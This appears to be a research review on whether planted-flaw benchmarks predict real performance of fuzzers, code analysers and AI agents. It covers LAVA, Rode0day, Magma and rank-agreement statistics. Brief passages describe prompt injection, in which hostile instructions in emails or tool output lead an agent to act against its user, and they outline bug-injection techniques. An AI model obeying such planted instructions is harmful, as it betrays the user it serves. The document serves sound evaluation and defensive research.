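# Do synthetic vulnerability benchmarks predict real-world risk for AI agents?

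## Planted flaws, real flaws and what it means for a test to predict

A synthetic vulnerability benchmark tests software tools or AI agents on deliberately planted flaws. In software security, the planted flaw is usually a bug that a researcher inserts into a working program (an injected bug) or writes into a small example program. In tests of AI agents, it is more often an attack or a trap, such as a web page containing hostile instructions, a tool that steals data, or a task that rewards breaking a rule. The score is the share of planted flaws that a tool finds or an agent falls for. Anyone who chooses a scanner or a model by that score assumes that performance on planted flaws carries over to naturally occurring ones, which nobody put there for a test. Whether it does must be settled by evidence, and the answer depends a good deal on what "carries over" means.

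Two kinds of bug-finding program dominate the software side of the subject. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual loop, in which the fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, alters them, runs the program on each altered version, keeps the versions that produce interesting behaviour to alter further, and stops at a goal or a time limit. A static analyser reads source code without running it and prints warnings that each give a location and a type of weakness. The general problem is undecidable, so analysers approximate. *Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues) explains that they therefore miss some flaws and raise false alarms about sound code.

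A CVE is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the catalogue, the vendor of the affected product or an outside security research organisation typically assigns the entry.

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) also includes in its definition the ability to take in results from the environment and a memory that lasts across interactions. Many agents get their tools from tool servers, which are programs that offer functions to a model through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the protocol's specification, developers should treat descriptions of what a tool does as untrusted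 unless they come from a trusted server.

Prompt injection is one reason for that caution. An attacker places instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a tool's output, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. Defenders try to detect these instructions or train models to ignore them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes these defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

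### Why testers plant flaws

Real bugs look plentiful, but their public records often lack the detail needed to test a tool. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, June 2026) reports that FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, expects about 66,000 new CVEs in 2026. The *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (CVE Program, 2026) record concern that AI tools are increasing the volume of reports. To score a tool, a tester needs the right version of the program, the location of the bug and, for a fuzzer, an input that triggers it. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) points out that public entries often lack enough detail to determine whether a fuzzer has rediscovered a given bug.

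Filling in that detail is slow. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016), a paper on inserting bugs automatically, cites an earlier team that needed about six months to assemble fourteen well-annotated historic bugs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran into the same shortage in a large trial of static analysers. According to *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), the organisers searched the whole bug tracker of Wireshark, a network analyser with a large code base, ended up with 49 real vulnerabilities, and planted 26 more.

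Natural flaws might become less scarce as AI tools find more bugs, but nobody will know how many a real program contains. A tester who runs a fuzzer on ordinary software and finds 30 bugs cannot tell whether 10 remain or 1,000, and so cannot calculate a miss rate. Ground truth, a known list of the flaws present, makes that calculation possible. It also prevents testers from counting the same bug more than once. Klees and colleagues applied one program's later patches in turn and found that nine patches accounted for all 57,142 crashing inputs that a popular rule of thumb had counted as distinct.

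Published bugs may also have shaped the tools under test. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues expected toolmakers to have trained their tools on any public bug, and noted that prices for new exploitable bugs start in the mid five figures. Bundt and colleagues point out that a collection of known bugs consists of those that earlier methods found, so it may favour small improvements on the same methods. Language models have a similar problem, since their training text may include both the bug report and the patch.

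According to NIST's researchers, a good test suite needs three qualities, but each readily available kind of test material has only two of them.

| Test material | Close to real code | Known flaws to check against | Enough comparable flaws for statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production software | Yes | No | Yes, if the code base is large |
| Software with published vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | No |
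| Synthetic test cases | No | Yes | Yes |

Injecting many bugs into production software gives testers a real program, a complete list of the injected bugs, and as many bugs as they need for statistical analysis. But the bugs themselves may not be realistic, a problem Bundt and colleagues call the "realism gap". An injected bug may use variable names no human would choose, or move data in ways that do not fit the rest of the program. Toolmakers can then tune a fuzzer to those oddities without making it any better at finding real bugs.

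### Level, order and coverage

People who ask whether a benchmark "predicts" real performance may have any of three questions in mind.

One question is whether a scanner that finds 60% of planted bugs will also find about 60% of real ones. The difference between the two figures is the level gap. NIST's trials contain signs of such a gap. In *Evaluating Bug Finders*, Delaitre and colleagues compared the precision of Java analysers (the share of their warnings that were correct) on synthetic cases and on two production programs, Openfire and JSPWiki. Precision was higher overall on the synthetic cases. It also differed between the two production programs, so there was no single real-world level for the synthetic score to match. The later *SATE VI Report*, also by Delaitre and colleagues, used injected bugs instead of small synthetic programs and found that tools detected injected and existing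 bugs at different rates.

If scanner A beats scanner B on planted flaws, will it also beat B on natural ones? Rankings can change even between sets of real programs. Klees and colleagues compared AFL, a widely used fuzzer, with AFLFast, which its developers had presented as an improvement. AFLFast generally did better on three utilities from the same software package, but showed no statistically significant advantage on two image and video programs. If two sets of real programs rank fuzzers somewhat differently, it is unreasonable to expect a planted set to match either ranking perfectly.

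Coverage is a separate matter of whether the test contains the kinds of flaw that occur in use. In *Evaluating Bug Finders*, the Java analyser with the broadest reach across 24 categories of weakness still missed credential-management flaws that two of its rivals could detect. A benchmark without that category would have hidden the difference. Agent-safety tests also vary in coverage. Li and colleagues sorted 40 benchmarks by the source of the pressure to misbehave. The source was hostile material in the agent's environment in 13, other agents in nine, the task or its incentives in eight, the agent's own tendencies in six, and a user asking for something harmful in only four. Those proportions reflect what researchers chose to build and are not an estimate of what agents meet at work.

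Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the outcome it is used to forecast, and it can differ across the three questions. A company choosing between two fuzzers mainly needs the order, but one deciding whether an agent is safe enough to handle payments needs the level, because the better of two agents may still be unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, follow an established view in measurement theory that validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. Bundt and colleagues raise the same problem for fuzzers when they ask whether injected bugs are "ecologically valid", meaning that conclusions drawn from them hold in a real-world setting.

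### Measuring whether two rankings agree

Researchers usually express rank agreement with one of three statistics. Kendall's tau (τ) works through the tools pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both tests put the same tool ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if no tools tie,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Suppose five tools, A to E, rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on planted bugs and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on real ones. Of the ten pairs of tools, two (A and B, D and E) change order and are discordant, while the other eight are concordant, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Someone who picks two of these tools at random and assumes that the one ranked higher on planted bugs also ranks higher on real ones will be right 80% of the time.

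Spearman's rho (ρ) is based on the distance d that each tool moves between the two rankings. With n tools and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Four of the five tools moved by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Tau for the same two rankings is 0.6, so the higher rho does not indicate stronger agreement. Because rho squares the distances, one tool that falls from first place to last lowers it more than several small swaps do.

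Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings, which is why Li and colleagues use it to compare four agent-safety benchmarks. The calculation adds up each tool's ranks across all m tests and measures how widely the totals spread. If n is the number of tools and S is the sum of the squared deviations of those totals from their mean, W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n)). W runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated rankings average 1/m, which is 0.5 for two tests and 0.25 for four. For the five tools above, S = 36 and W = 0.9, which is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if the chance average were 0.

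All three statistics are unreliable when there are few tools. Five tools can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those give a tau of 0.6 or more against any fixed ranking, so about 12% of the time chance alone would produce a tau as high as the one above. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with agents. Two safety measures had a rho of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safe behaviour. Across 18 models, rho was +0.02, and a quarter of random seven-model subsets showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

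Scores can also mislead because they are noisy, particularly for fuzzers, which rely on randomness. Klees and colleagues ran two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on a program called nm. One AFL run produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run about 800, but the medians of 30 runs were 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast. A tester who ran each fuzzer only once could have published the wrong order, and planted bugs would not have been the cause.

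Even if planted and real bugs rank tools identically, with no noise, a tool's score on planted bugs can be far from the share of real bugs it finds. If five hypothetical tools find 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40% of planted bugs but 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4% of real ones, the rankings match perfectly (τ = 1), yet every planted score is ten times too high. Conversely, if three tools find 30, 20 and 10% of planted bugs and 10, 20 and 30% of real ones, the average score is correct but the ranking is reversed.

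### How the flaw mix can reverse a ranking

A planted test can mislead even when each planted flaw is a perfect copy of a real one, if its flaw mix (the share of each kind of flaw) differs from the mix in real use. In an example with invented numbers, two agents face both deliberate attacks and ordinary hazards, such as an ambiguous request or a tool that returns out-of-date information.

| | Fails on attacks | Fails on ordinary hazards | Overall, 90% attacks | Overall, 1% attacks |
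|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 2% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.9% |
| Agent Y | 10% | 2% | 9.2% | 2.1% |

An agent's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on attacks and on other problems, weighted by how often each occurs. If 90% of cases are attacks, agent X fails in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8% of cases and agent Y in 9.2%, so a security benchmark with that mix would rank X well ahead. In a workplace where attacks make up 1% of the problems an agent meets, X fails in 9.9% of cases and Y in 2.1%. The ranking reverses when attacks fall below half of the mix, even though each agent's two underlying failure rates are accurate and unchanged.

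Such a reversal can happen only if one agent handles attacks better and the other handles ordinary hazards better. Static analysers do differ in their strengths from one kind of flaw to the next. *Evaluating Bug Finders* cites a study in which the US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software ran nine tools on about 60,000 synthetic test cases covering 177 types of weakness. The tools' rankings by precision and by recall (the share of flaws found) varied with the type of weakness.

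The *SATE VI Report* warns that weaknesses in synthetic cases may occur at different rates in production software. Synthetic suites also often pair each flawed case with a sound one, whereas sound code vastly outnumbers flawed code in practice. A tool that flagged everything would be right half the time on a paired suite but almost never on a real program.

The formulas for some headline scores make them depend on the share of test cases that are unsafe. Wang and colleagues examined a benchmark in which a model labels records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, and the score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Unsafe records made up 52.7% of the total, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.690 and beaten five of the 21 models in the study. If only 1% of records were unsafe, the same strategy would score about 0.02.

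If a benchmark has the wrong mix of flaws, users can correct for this by weighting its results for each kind of flaw according to the mix in their own setting. To do this, they need separate results for each kind and need to know their own mix. The correction can't account for kinds of flaw that the benchmark doesn't contain.

### From failure rate to risk

A failure rate, even one with the right mix, is not yet a risk. It gives the share of hazardous situations that go wrong. Risk is the harm to expect over some period, and it depends also on exposure (how often the agent meets each kind of hazard) and severity (how much damage a failure does). For each kind of hazard,

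expected harm = number of encounters × failure rate × harm per failure,

and the total risk is the sum over all kinds.

Suppose agents X and Y each meet 10,000 hazardous situations a month, of which 1% are attacks. Two attacks succeed against X, which also mishandles 990 ordinary hazards. Ten attacks succeed against Y, which mishandles 198 ordinary hazards. Y is much safer by number of failures, with 208 to X's 992. But Y suffers eight more successful attacks while X makes 792 more ordinary mistakes, so the ranking reverses again if a successful attack does more than 99 times the harm of an ordinary mistake. At $10 for a mistake and $5,000 for an attack (also invented figures), X costs $19,900 a month and Y $51,980. The security benchmark that favoured X would then have ranked the agents correctly, but only because the severity of attacks happened to make up for its unrealistic mix of hazards.

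Exposure depends as much on the deployment as on the agent. The same model may read only internal documents in one company and mail from strangers in another. Attackers also choose their targets, so if Y became known as easy to hijack, attacks on it might rise above 1%. In conventional software security, FIRST already advises organisations to prioritise the vulnerabilities that pose the greatest risk in their own environment instead of relying on severity scores alone, as SecurityBrief reported.

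Severity matters especially for agents because nobody can recall a payment or an email that an agent has already sent, whereas a filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it. But Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 79% scored only pass or fail. With that scoring, an agent that leaks a customer database scores the same as one that sends a meeting invitation to the wrong colleague.

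## Fuzzers on injected bugs: LAVA-M and Rode0day

Fuzzers are a convenient starting point for comparing planted flaws with natural ones, because researchers have injected thousands of bugs into programs and a crash is an unambiguous result. Most of those bugs come from LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), a system that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published in 2016. LAVA edits the source code of a C program so that one particular input makes the program read or write memory it should not. The best-known benchmark built with LAVA is LAVA-M, which consists of four small utilities with 2,265 listed bugs. Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding contest, later used LAVA and a few other methods to plant bugs in larger programs.

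### How LAVA plants a bug

A planted bug should be possible to trigger, but only rarely, and the program should otherwise keep working. To achieve this, LAVA looks for parts of the input that the program hardly uses and ties a memory error to them. Cruder sabotage doesn't work. When Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues replaced a string-copying function in the command shell bash with a riskier one, bash crashed immediately.

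LAVA first runs the program on a sample input, gives every input byte its own label, and tracks the labels as the program copies and combines data. This technique, dynamic taint analysis, shows which input bytes each variable depends on at each moment. LAVA then picks out values that are dead, uncomplicated and available. A value is dead if the bytes behind it have decided few or no branches in the program, so that changing them leaves the program on the same path. For example, the utility `file`, which identifies file types, made no use of bytes 28 to 32 when it read a program's header, so an attacker could write anything there without changing the path `file` takes. A value is uncomplicated if it is a direct copy of input bytes or close to one. LAVA measures this by the depth of the calculation behind the value, which is 0 for a copy, 1 for the sum of two copies, and one more for each further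 byte a loop adds to that sum. A value is available if some variable holds it at the given point in the run.

LAVA next looks for an attack point, a later place in the same run where the program passes a pointer or a number to a function. It adds code that stores the unused value when it appears and fetches it again at the attack point. There the value meets a test against a magic value, an arbitrary constant. If the two are equal, the function receives a corrupted argument. In simplified form:

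```
x = four input bytes that the program does not use
store(x)
...
y = fetch()
if y == 0x6c617661:                  # the letters "lava"
    destination = destination + y    # now far outside the buffer
copy(data, destination)
```

Finally, LAVA compiles the altered program, writes the magic value into the right four bytes of the sample input, and keeps the bug only if the program crashes. The team tested 2,000 candidate bugs in each of two programs, and 774 worked in file and 192 in bash, which is much larger. Every bug LAVA keeps therefore comes with an input that triggers it. Setting those four bytes at random has a one in 2³² chance, or about one in 4.3 billion, of triggering the bug.

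Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues argued that such bugs are realistic in the sense that matters for testing bug-finding tools. Until LAVA stores the unused bytes, the program runs its original code on real input, and the tool has to get through all of that code. In a large share of candidate bugs, the attack also comes soon after the bytes are stored, so there is little artificial data flow between the two. The team conceded that LAVA could inject only buffer overflows (accesses beyond the end of a block of memory), and doubted that the method would ever produce logic errors or cryptographic flaws.

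### Over-fitting to the trigger

LAVA-M's bugs all follow the pattern in the pseudocode. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had used more varied triggers in an earlier set, LAVA-1, but found that such bugs interfered with one another when a program contained several. In a first trial of five hours per program, a well-known fuzzer found 16 of LAVA-M's 2,265 bugs. A second tool found 27 by symbolic execution, which collects the conditions along a path through the code and solves for an input that satisfies them all. Only two bugs were found by both tools. The team took this small overlap as a sign that LAVA did not favour one strategy.

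The results on LAVA-1 suggest that the fuzzer's score mostly reflected the odds of hitting a triggering value by altering bytes at random. Some LAVA-1 bugs are triggered by any value in a range. The fuzzer found 79% of the bugs with a range of about two million values, but none of those that needed one exact value or a value within a range of 128.

A tester can easily change those odds, because the magic value has to appear somewhere in the compiled program. The tester can extract all the program's constants and give them to the fuzzer as a dictionary, a list of tokens to insert into inputs. In 24-hour runs by Bundt and colleagues, AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs (under 2%) without such a dictionary and 655 (76%) with one, using the same search algorithm.

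Another shortcut is to split the comparison. A fuzzer that must match four bytes at once faces 4.3 billion possibilities, but one that gets a signal after each correct byte needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had already noted that a byte-by-byte comparison would let coverage-guided fuzzers find a bug this way. Their prototype compared all four bytes in a single step, but a fuzzer can split that comparison itself.

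Dictionaries and split comparisons also help on real programs, which contain keywords and file signatures too. But when every bug in a benchmark is behind the same kind of comparison, a technique for passing that comparison can determine the entire result. According to Klees and colleagues, LAVA's own developers had shown by 2018 that fairly simple techniques find all the LAVA-M bugs. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) cites later analyses that found LAVA's bugs to be unlike real vulnerabilities, prone to over-fitting and effectively solved.

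For the Rode0day bugs, the developers tried to make the trigger harder. Some of the new bugs depend on three unused values from the input (x, y and z) and a constant C, and fire only when one of these equations holds:

C(x + y) = z

xy − z = C

(x + 2)(y + 3)(z + 1) = C

Setting two of the three unknowns to 0 or 1 can reduce each equation to something about as simple as the original comparison, even though the second and third multiply unknowns together, which should make them harder for a solver. Bundt and colleagues found this shortcut in several of the inputs that fuzzers had produced for one such bug in tcpdump, a network packet analyser. With x and y both 0, the second equation becomes −z = C, and with y = 1 and z = 0, it becomes x = C. The first becomes z = C when x = 0 and y = 1, and the third becomes 3(x + 2) = C when y and z are both 0.

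After the change, the fuzzers still differed widely in how long they took to find the tcpdump bug. Angora, which tracks how input bytes flow into each condition, found it in a median of about 100 seconds. QSYM, which combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, needed 7,961 seconds. AFL found it only in week-long runs, after a median of about three days, probably because its dictionary happened to contain C. Across the benchmark, Bundt and colleagues measured median times of about 60 seconds for the easier LAVA-M programs and 240 seconds for the easier Rode0day ones. Even the harder Rode0day programs took only about three hours, well within an ordinary fuzzing campaign.

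### Fifty known bugs that no fuzzer found

Bundt and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons between injected and natural bugs. They tested eight fuzzers on the four LAVA-M utilities and 16 Rode0day challenges made from ten open-source programs. Their eight experiments varied the dictionary, access to source code, the number of processors and the running time (from one to 28 days), and used 733,000 CPU-hours in total.

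On injected bugs, QSYM did best overall and found the most bugs in ten of the 16 Rode0day challenges. Four other fuzzers each came first in at least one of the remaining six, though some of those leads weren't statistically significant. The ranking of fuzzers therefore varied even from one set of injected bugs to another.

Three of the programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs: 28 in tcpdump, 18 in the database engine SQLite and four in the file utility. The fuzzers found none of them. The gap was widest in one version of the file utility, where they found all 72 injected bugs and none of the four natural ones.

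The test set-up partly explains the zero. Most of the known natural bugs corrupt memory without causing a recognisable crash unless the program is compiled with a sanitizer, extra code that stops the program at the first invalid memory access. The team had left sanitizers out because LAVA bugs crash without them. Also, all 17 tcpdump bugs for which the team had triggering inputs require different command-line options from those the contest used, so the vulnerable code never ran and no fuzzer could have found them with any input.

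The set-up does not explain everything, however. Bundt and colleagues replayed the known triggering inputs and recorded which blocks of code each one executed. In SQLite, the fuzzers did not reach about a third of these blocks (3,507 of 10,454) in any experiment. In the file utility, they missed only 13 of 1,831 blocks, and two of the four bugs there needed no sanitizer. The fuzzers apparently could not satisfy the conditions for reaching those last few blocks, which included a string comparison.

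The location of the injected bugs partly explains the difference. The team defined a program's "main path" as the steps between blocks of code that fuzzers typically discovered within an hour. Of the 204 bugs injected into the three programs, 172 were at most one step from this path, because LAVA can plant a bug only along a path that its sample input has already taken. By contrast, the two natural bugs in file that needed no sanitizer were at least two functions away from the main path. Bundt and colleagues cite earlier research indicating that the effort needed to reach new code grows exponentially, so even a short extra distance can require much more effort.

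These results establish a level gap for the programs in the study, since fuzzers did far better on the injected bugs than on the known natural ones. The size of the gap is less certain. File had been under continuous automated testing for years, which had presumably removed its easier bugs, and fuzzers might do better on natural bugs in a little-tested program. The fuzzers in the study found none of the four natural bugs in file, but Bundt and colleagues mention a later experiment in which improved versions of the fuzzers AFL++ and Honggfuzz occasionally found one in a 24-hour run. They never found more than one per run, but found three of the four across all runs.

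The experiment can't show whether fuzzers that rank higher on injected bugs also rank higher on natural ones, because none of the eight found any natural bugs.

### What real triggers look like

A benchmark of planted bugs may rank fuzzers wrongly if finding those bugs takes different abilities from finding real ones. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) looked for such differences between 2,669 artificial bugs and 80 CVEs. Of the artificial bugs, 587 came from LAVA-M, 1,963 from Rode0day and 119 from the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a contest for which security experts wrote small flawed programs by hand. The CVEs were memory-corruption bugs in 40 open-source products, and the researchers reproduced and traced each one manually.

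| | LAVA-M | Rode0day | CGC | Real CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic values that are 32-bit integers | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Magic values that are single characters | 8% | 10% | 40% | 51% |
| Input transformed before the comparison | 0% | 8% | 40% | 61.8% |

Real programs also compare input with constants, but about half of those constants are single characters, which a fuzzer can match in at most 256 attempts. The input has also usually been converted or changed by arithmetic before the comparison, so copying the constant into the input would not work. The hand-written CGC bugs are closer to the real ones on all three measures, which suggests that the mismatch comes from LAVA's method of planting bugs rather than from planting bugs in general.

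Real bugs often also require the program to be in a certain state. Geng and colleagues give the example of CVE-2009-2286, where a program copies text into a 128-character buffer. An input can reach the faulty line and do no harm if the text is short. A LAVA-M bug has no such requirement and crashes the program as soon as the magic value matches.

To see whether these differences affect results, the researchers altered the bugs in one LAVA-M program, base64, and ran AFL on each version five times for five hours. When they changed the constants to a more realistic mixture of types, AFL found many more crashes. When they transformed the input before the comparison, AFL found none, but it had found so few in the original that the difference was not statistically significant. With both changes, AFL did significantly better than on the original.

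More realistic triggers therefore made the bugs easier for AFL, even though Bundt and colleagues found that injected bugs are easier for fuzzers overall. Both findings can hold because LAVA puts its bugs in places that are easy to reach but guards them with a comparison that is unusually hard for a fuzzer relying on random changes. A tool that explores code well but matches constants poorly gains little from the easy locations and is held back by the comparison. This suggests that injected bugs distort the ranking of tools as well as their scores, but the evidence is indirect. Geng and colleagues altered one program, tested one fuzzer and counted distinct crashes, which can far outnumber distinct bugs.

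### AFL and Angora change places

Geng and colleagues also write that Angora detects almost all LAVA bugs and AFL does worse, but that AFL finds some real vulnerabilities Angora misses. They name three CVEs and cite an earlier experiment.

That experiment involved no LAVA bugs, so the LAVA results in the reversal come from other studies. It compared fuzzers on only one type of bug, use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The test set had 15 of these bugs in 14 real programs. Angora could not run on two of the programs. Of the 13 bugs in the others, AFL found 11 within 24 hours and Angora found three. In one version of the utility readelf, Angora covered more of the relevant code than any other fuzzer but still missed the bug. Triggering a use-after-free bug depends on the order in which the program allocates, releases and uses memory, and being able to match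 constants helps little with that.

*SAVIOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner comparison, though it was written for another purpose. The paper introduces a fuzzer of the same name and compares it with rivals on LAVA-M and eight real programs. Each fuzzer ran five times on each program, for 24 hours each time. For the real programs, the team counted violations reported by a sanitizer that detects undefined behaviour, such as an integer overflow or an access outside an array. Six fuzzers completed both tests. The totals below add up the paper's figures for each program.

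| Fuzzer | LAVA-M bugs | Rank | Violations in real programs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIOR | 2,349 | 1 | 465 | 1 |
| Driller | 1,961 | 2 | 377 | 3 |
| Angora | 1,872 | 3 | 297 | 6 |
| QSYM | 1,378 | 4 | 389 | 2 |
| AFLGo | 3 | 5 | 335 | 5 |
| AFL | 0 | 6 | 367 | 4 |

(SAVIOR's total exceeds 2,265 because LAVA-M contains injected bugs that its official list omits.)

AFL found no bugs on LAVA-M and Angora found 1,872, but on the real programs AFL triggered 70 more violations than Angora. Much of that lead came from tcpdump, where AFL triggered 87 and Angora 43, but AFL also led in four other programs, tied in two and trailed in one.

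Over all six fuzzers, ten of the 15 pairs keep their order and five change it, which gives weak agreement of τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. Random orderings of six tools would agree at least this closely about 23% of the time. SAVIOR, the team's own tool, ranks first in both orderings. Among the other five fuzzers, five pairs agree and five disagree, so τ is 0.

Chen and colleagues explain why Angora does so well on LAVA-M. When Angora reaches a condition that compares some function of the input with a constant, it first tries the constant itself. In LAVA-M the function is always a plain copy, so the first attempt succeeds. Because this reasonable first step solves every bug, Angora could do well even if its developers never tuned it to the benchmark.

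The team's charts also separate reaching a bug from triggering it. All the fuzzers, including AFL, reached the code containing the LAVA-M bugs almost at once. They differed only in how well they matched the magic value needed to trigger each bug. Bundt and colleagues likewise found that injected bugs lie close to easily reached code. LAVA-M therefore hardly tests exploration, which takes up much of a fuzzer's effort in real programs.

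LAVA-M also exaggerates the differences between fuzzers. QSYM beat AFL by 1,378 to 0 on injected bugs, but by only 389 to 367, or 6%, on real programs. Someone who chose QSYM because of its LAVA-M score would have picked the better fuzzer, but gained much less than the score implied.

Both sides of the comparison have weaknesses. One LAVA-M program, who, contains 94% of the listed bugs, so it dominates the totals. On the other three programs alone, QSYM overtakes Angora, with 134 bugs to 129, and AFL stays last. In the real programs, a violation is not necessarily a bug. Chen and colleagues examined all 481 violations that SAVIOR triggered in these programs and three others, and judged 238 of them likely to be harmless. They did not sort the other fuzzers' violations this way. If AFL's violations were harmless more often than Angora's, the reversal between those two fuzzers could shrink or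 disappear.

The three tools that combine fuzzing with symbolic execution (SAVIOR, Driller and QSYM) do well on both injected and real bugs, taking three of the top four places on LAVA-M and the top three on the real programs. QSYM also led in the Rode0day experiments. Injected bugs may therefore be better for showing that a technique is useful than for ranking the tools that use it. One exception is the use-after-free experiment, where QSYM found one bug fewer than AFL.

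### The case for injected bugs, and newer ways to make them

Bundt and colleagues argue that it is simplistic to conclude that injected bugs are unfit for evaluating fuzzers. They say injection makes large comparisons possible with little effort and can expose the strengths and weaknesses of different approaches. Their experiments support the second point. They could show what the dictionary did for AFL, and how solvers got around the three-variable equations, only because they knew every injected bug and its trigger. This supports using injected bugs as a diagnostic tool, but it does not show that the total score is a good predictor of performance on natural bugs.

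Injected bugs are also easy to replace because they take little effort to produce. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues wanted sets of bugs that testers could use briefly and then discard, so that no tool could learn them. New bugs prevent a tool from memorising particular answers, but it can still over-fit to the trigger, because a new batch with new constants has the same form.

Bundt and colleagues therefore propose triggers modelled on the conditions in real bugs, defences against dictionaries and split comparisons, and injection points further from the main path. The last change is the most difficult. Injecting bugs along the path of a sample input ensures that they can be triggered but limits them to code that the input reaches, while an injector that chooses any place in the code may plant bugs that no input can reach. For example, one Rode0day challenge has 97 bugs at the edge of the code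 that earlier inputs had covered, with no triggering inputs supplied. The fuzzers found one, and nobody knows how many of the other 96 can be triggered, so the benchmark can't give a reliable miss rate.

Program analysis could find reachable places to inject bugs deeper in the code, but bug-finding tools use the same kinds of analysis. Bundt and colleagues warn that how hard the bugs are to find would then depend on the abilities of the tools under test.

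*EvilCoder* (Pewny and Holz, 2020), a system first presented in 2016, traces data from a user-controlled source to a sensitive function, finds the check that makes the connection safe, and removes or weakens it. The resulting bug resembles a mistake a programmer might make and does not depend on a magic value. In one test, EvilCoder recreated a real CVE from the patched version of the program. Unlike LAVA, however, it does not confirm that an input can exploit the bug. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019), which presents a rival injector, adds that EvilCoder's bugs are limited by the static analysis used to find injection sites, which may bias comparisons of static analysers.

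*HyperPUT* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) avoids the reachability problem by generating the entire program. It starts with a block of code that fails when run, then wraps it in layers of comparisons, loops and string checks. Testers can choose how deeply to nest the bug, and the system still supplies the input that triggers it. This helps show which structures defeat which tools, but the whole program is synthetic, and Felici and colleagues say there is no guarantee in advance that the results represent real-world bugs. Benchmarks such as Magma instead reinsert real, previously fixed bugs into current programs.

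Researchers have recently begun using language models to inject bugs. *AVIATOR* (2025) uses a chain of model-based agents to add a chosen type of weakness to a safe function. One agent lists the safeguards that prevent the weakness, and another alters the code using retrieved real-world examples. The method resembles EvilCoder's, but it uses a model instead of fixed rules to analyze the code.

*CyberForge* (2026) works on whole software repositories and combines model-written bugs with a proof that each one works. Its first method chooses a site using the fuzzing set-up of a project in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously tests open-source software. An agent then writes the vulnerability. The altered program must pass its unit tests, and the agent must supply a script that demonstrates the flaw in a single run. The second method goes beyond the code that existing fuzzing set-ups reach. It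 either matches sites to the patterns of known CVEs or sends specialist agents to explore the code, and a language model scores how plausible and reachable each proposed flaw is.

These methods address LAVA's two main defects, the uniform trigger and the dependence on a path already taken. They may also bring back, in a new form, the problem that Bundt and colleagues described. If a language model chooses where a flaw would be plausible, a bug-finding agent built on a similar model may look in the same places, and so do better on these bugs than on the ones human programmers make. However plausible the injected code looks, testers could find out only by running the same tools on natural bugs and comparing the two rankings.

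## Fuzzers on real bugs put back into current code: Magma and FixReverter

A third kind of test bug falls between the injected and the natural. It is a programmer's accidental mistake that was fixed and that a tester later puts back into the current version of the program. Its trigger and location are real, and the tester knows it is there. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) did this by hand for 118 bugs in seven widely used open-source programs. In *FixReverter*, Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022) automated a looser version with a tool that finds code resembling a past fix and removes it.

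### How Magma puts a bug back

Earlier collections of real bugs used old releases and averaged only one or two bugs per program. Hazimeh and colleagues instead took fixes from across a program's history and reversed them all in one recent version, which they call forward-porting. For each bug, they read the report, undid the fix, and worked out the exact condition under which the fault occurs. Just before the faulty code, they added a check that records whether a fuzzer has reached the bug, meaning the program got to that line, and whether it has triggered the bug, meaning the condition also held. The bugs span 11 classes of weakness, whereas LAVA-M has only one.

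One of them, CVE-2018-13785, is a division by zero in libpng, a library that reads PNG images. In simplified form:

```
row_factor = width * channels * (bit_depth > 8 ? 2 : 1)
             + 1 + (interlaced ? 6 : 0)
record(row_factor == 0)               # Magma's check
if (height > 4294967295 / row_factor) ...
```

row_factor can be zero even though the formula adds 1, because the program does this arithmetic in 32 bits, where results wrap round to zero at 2³², or 4,294,967,296. An ordinary 8-bit colour image has three channels. If it is not interlaced and its header gives a width of 1,431,655,765 pixels, the sum is 3 × 1,431,655,765 + 1 = 2³², and the program divides by zero.

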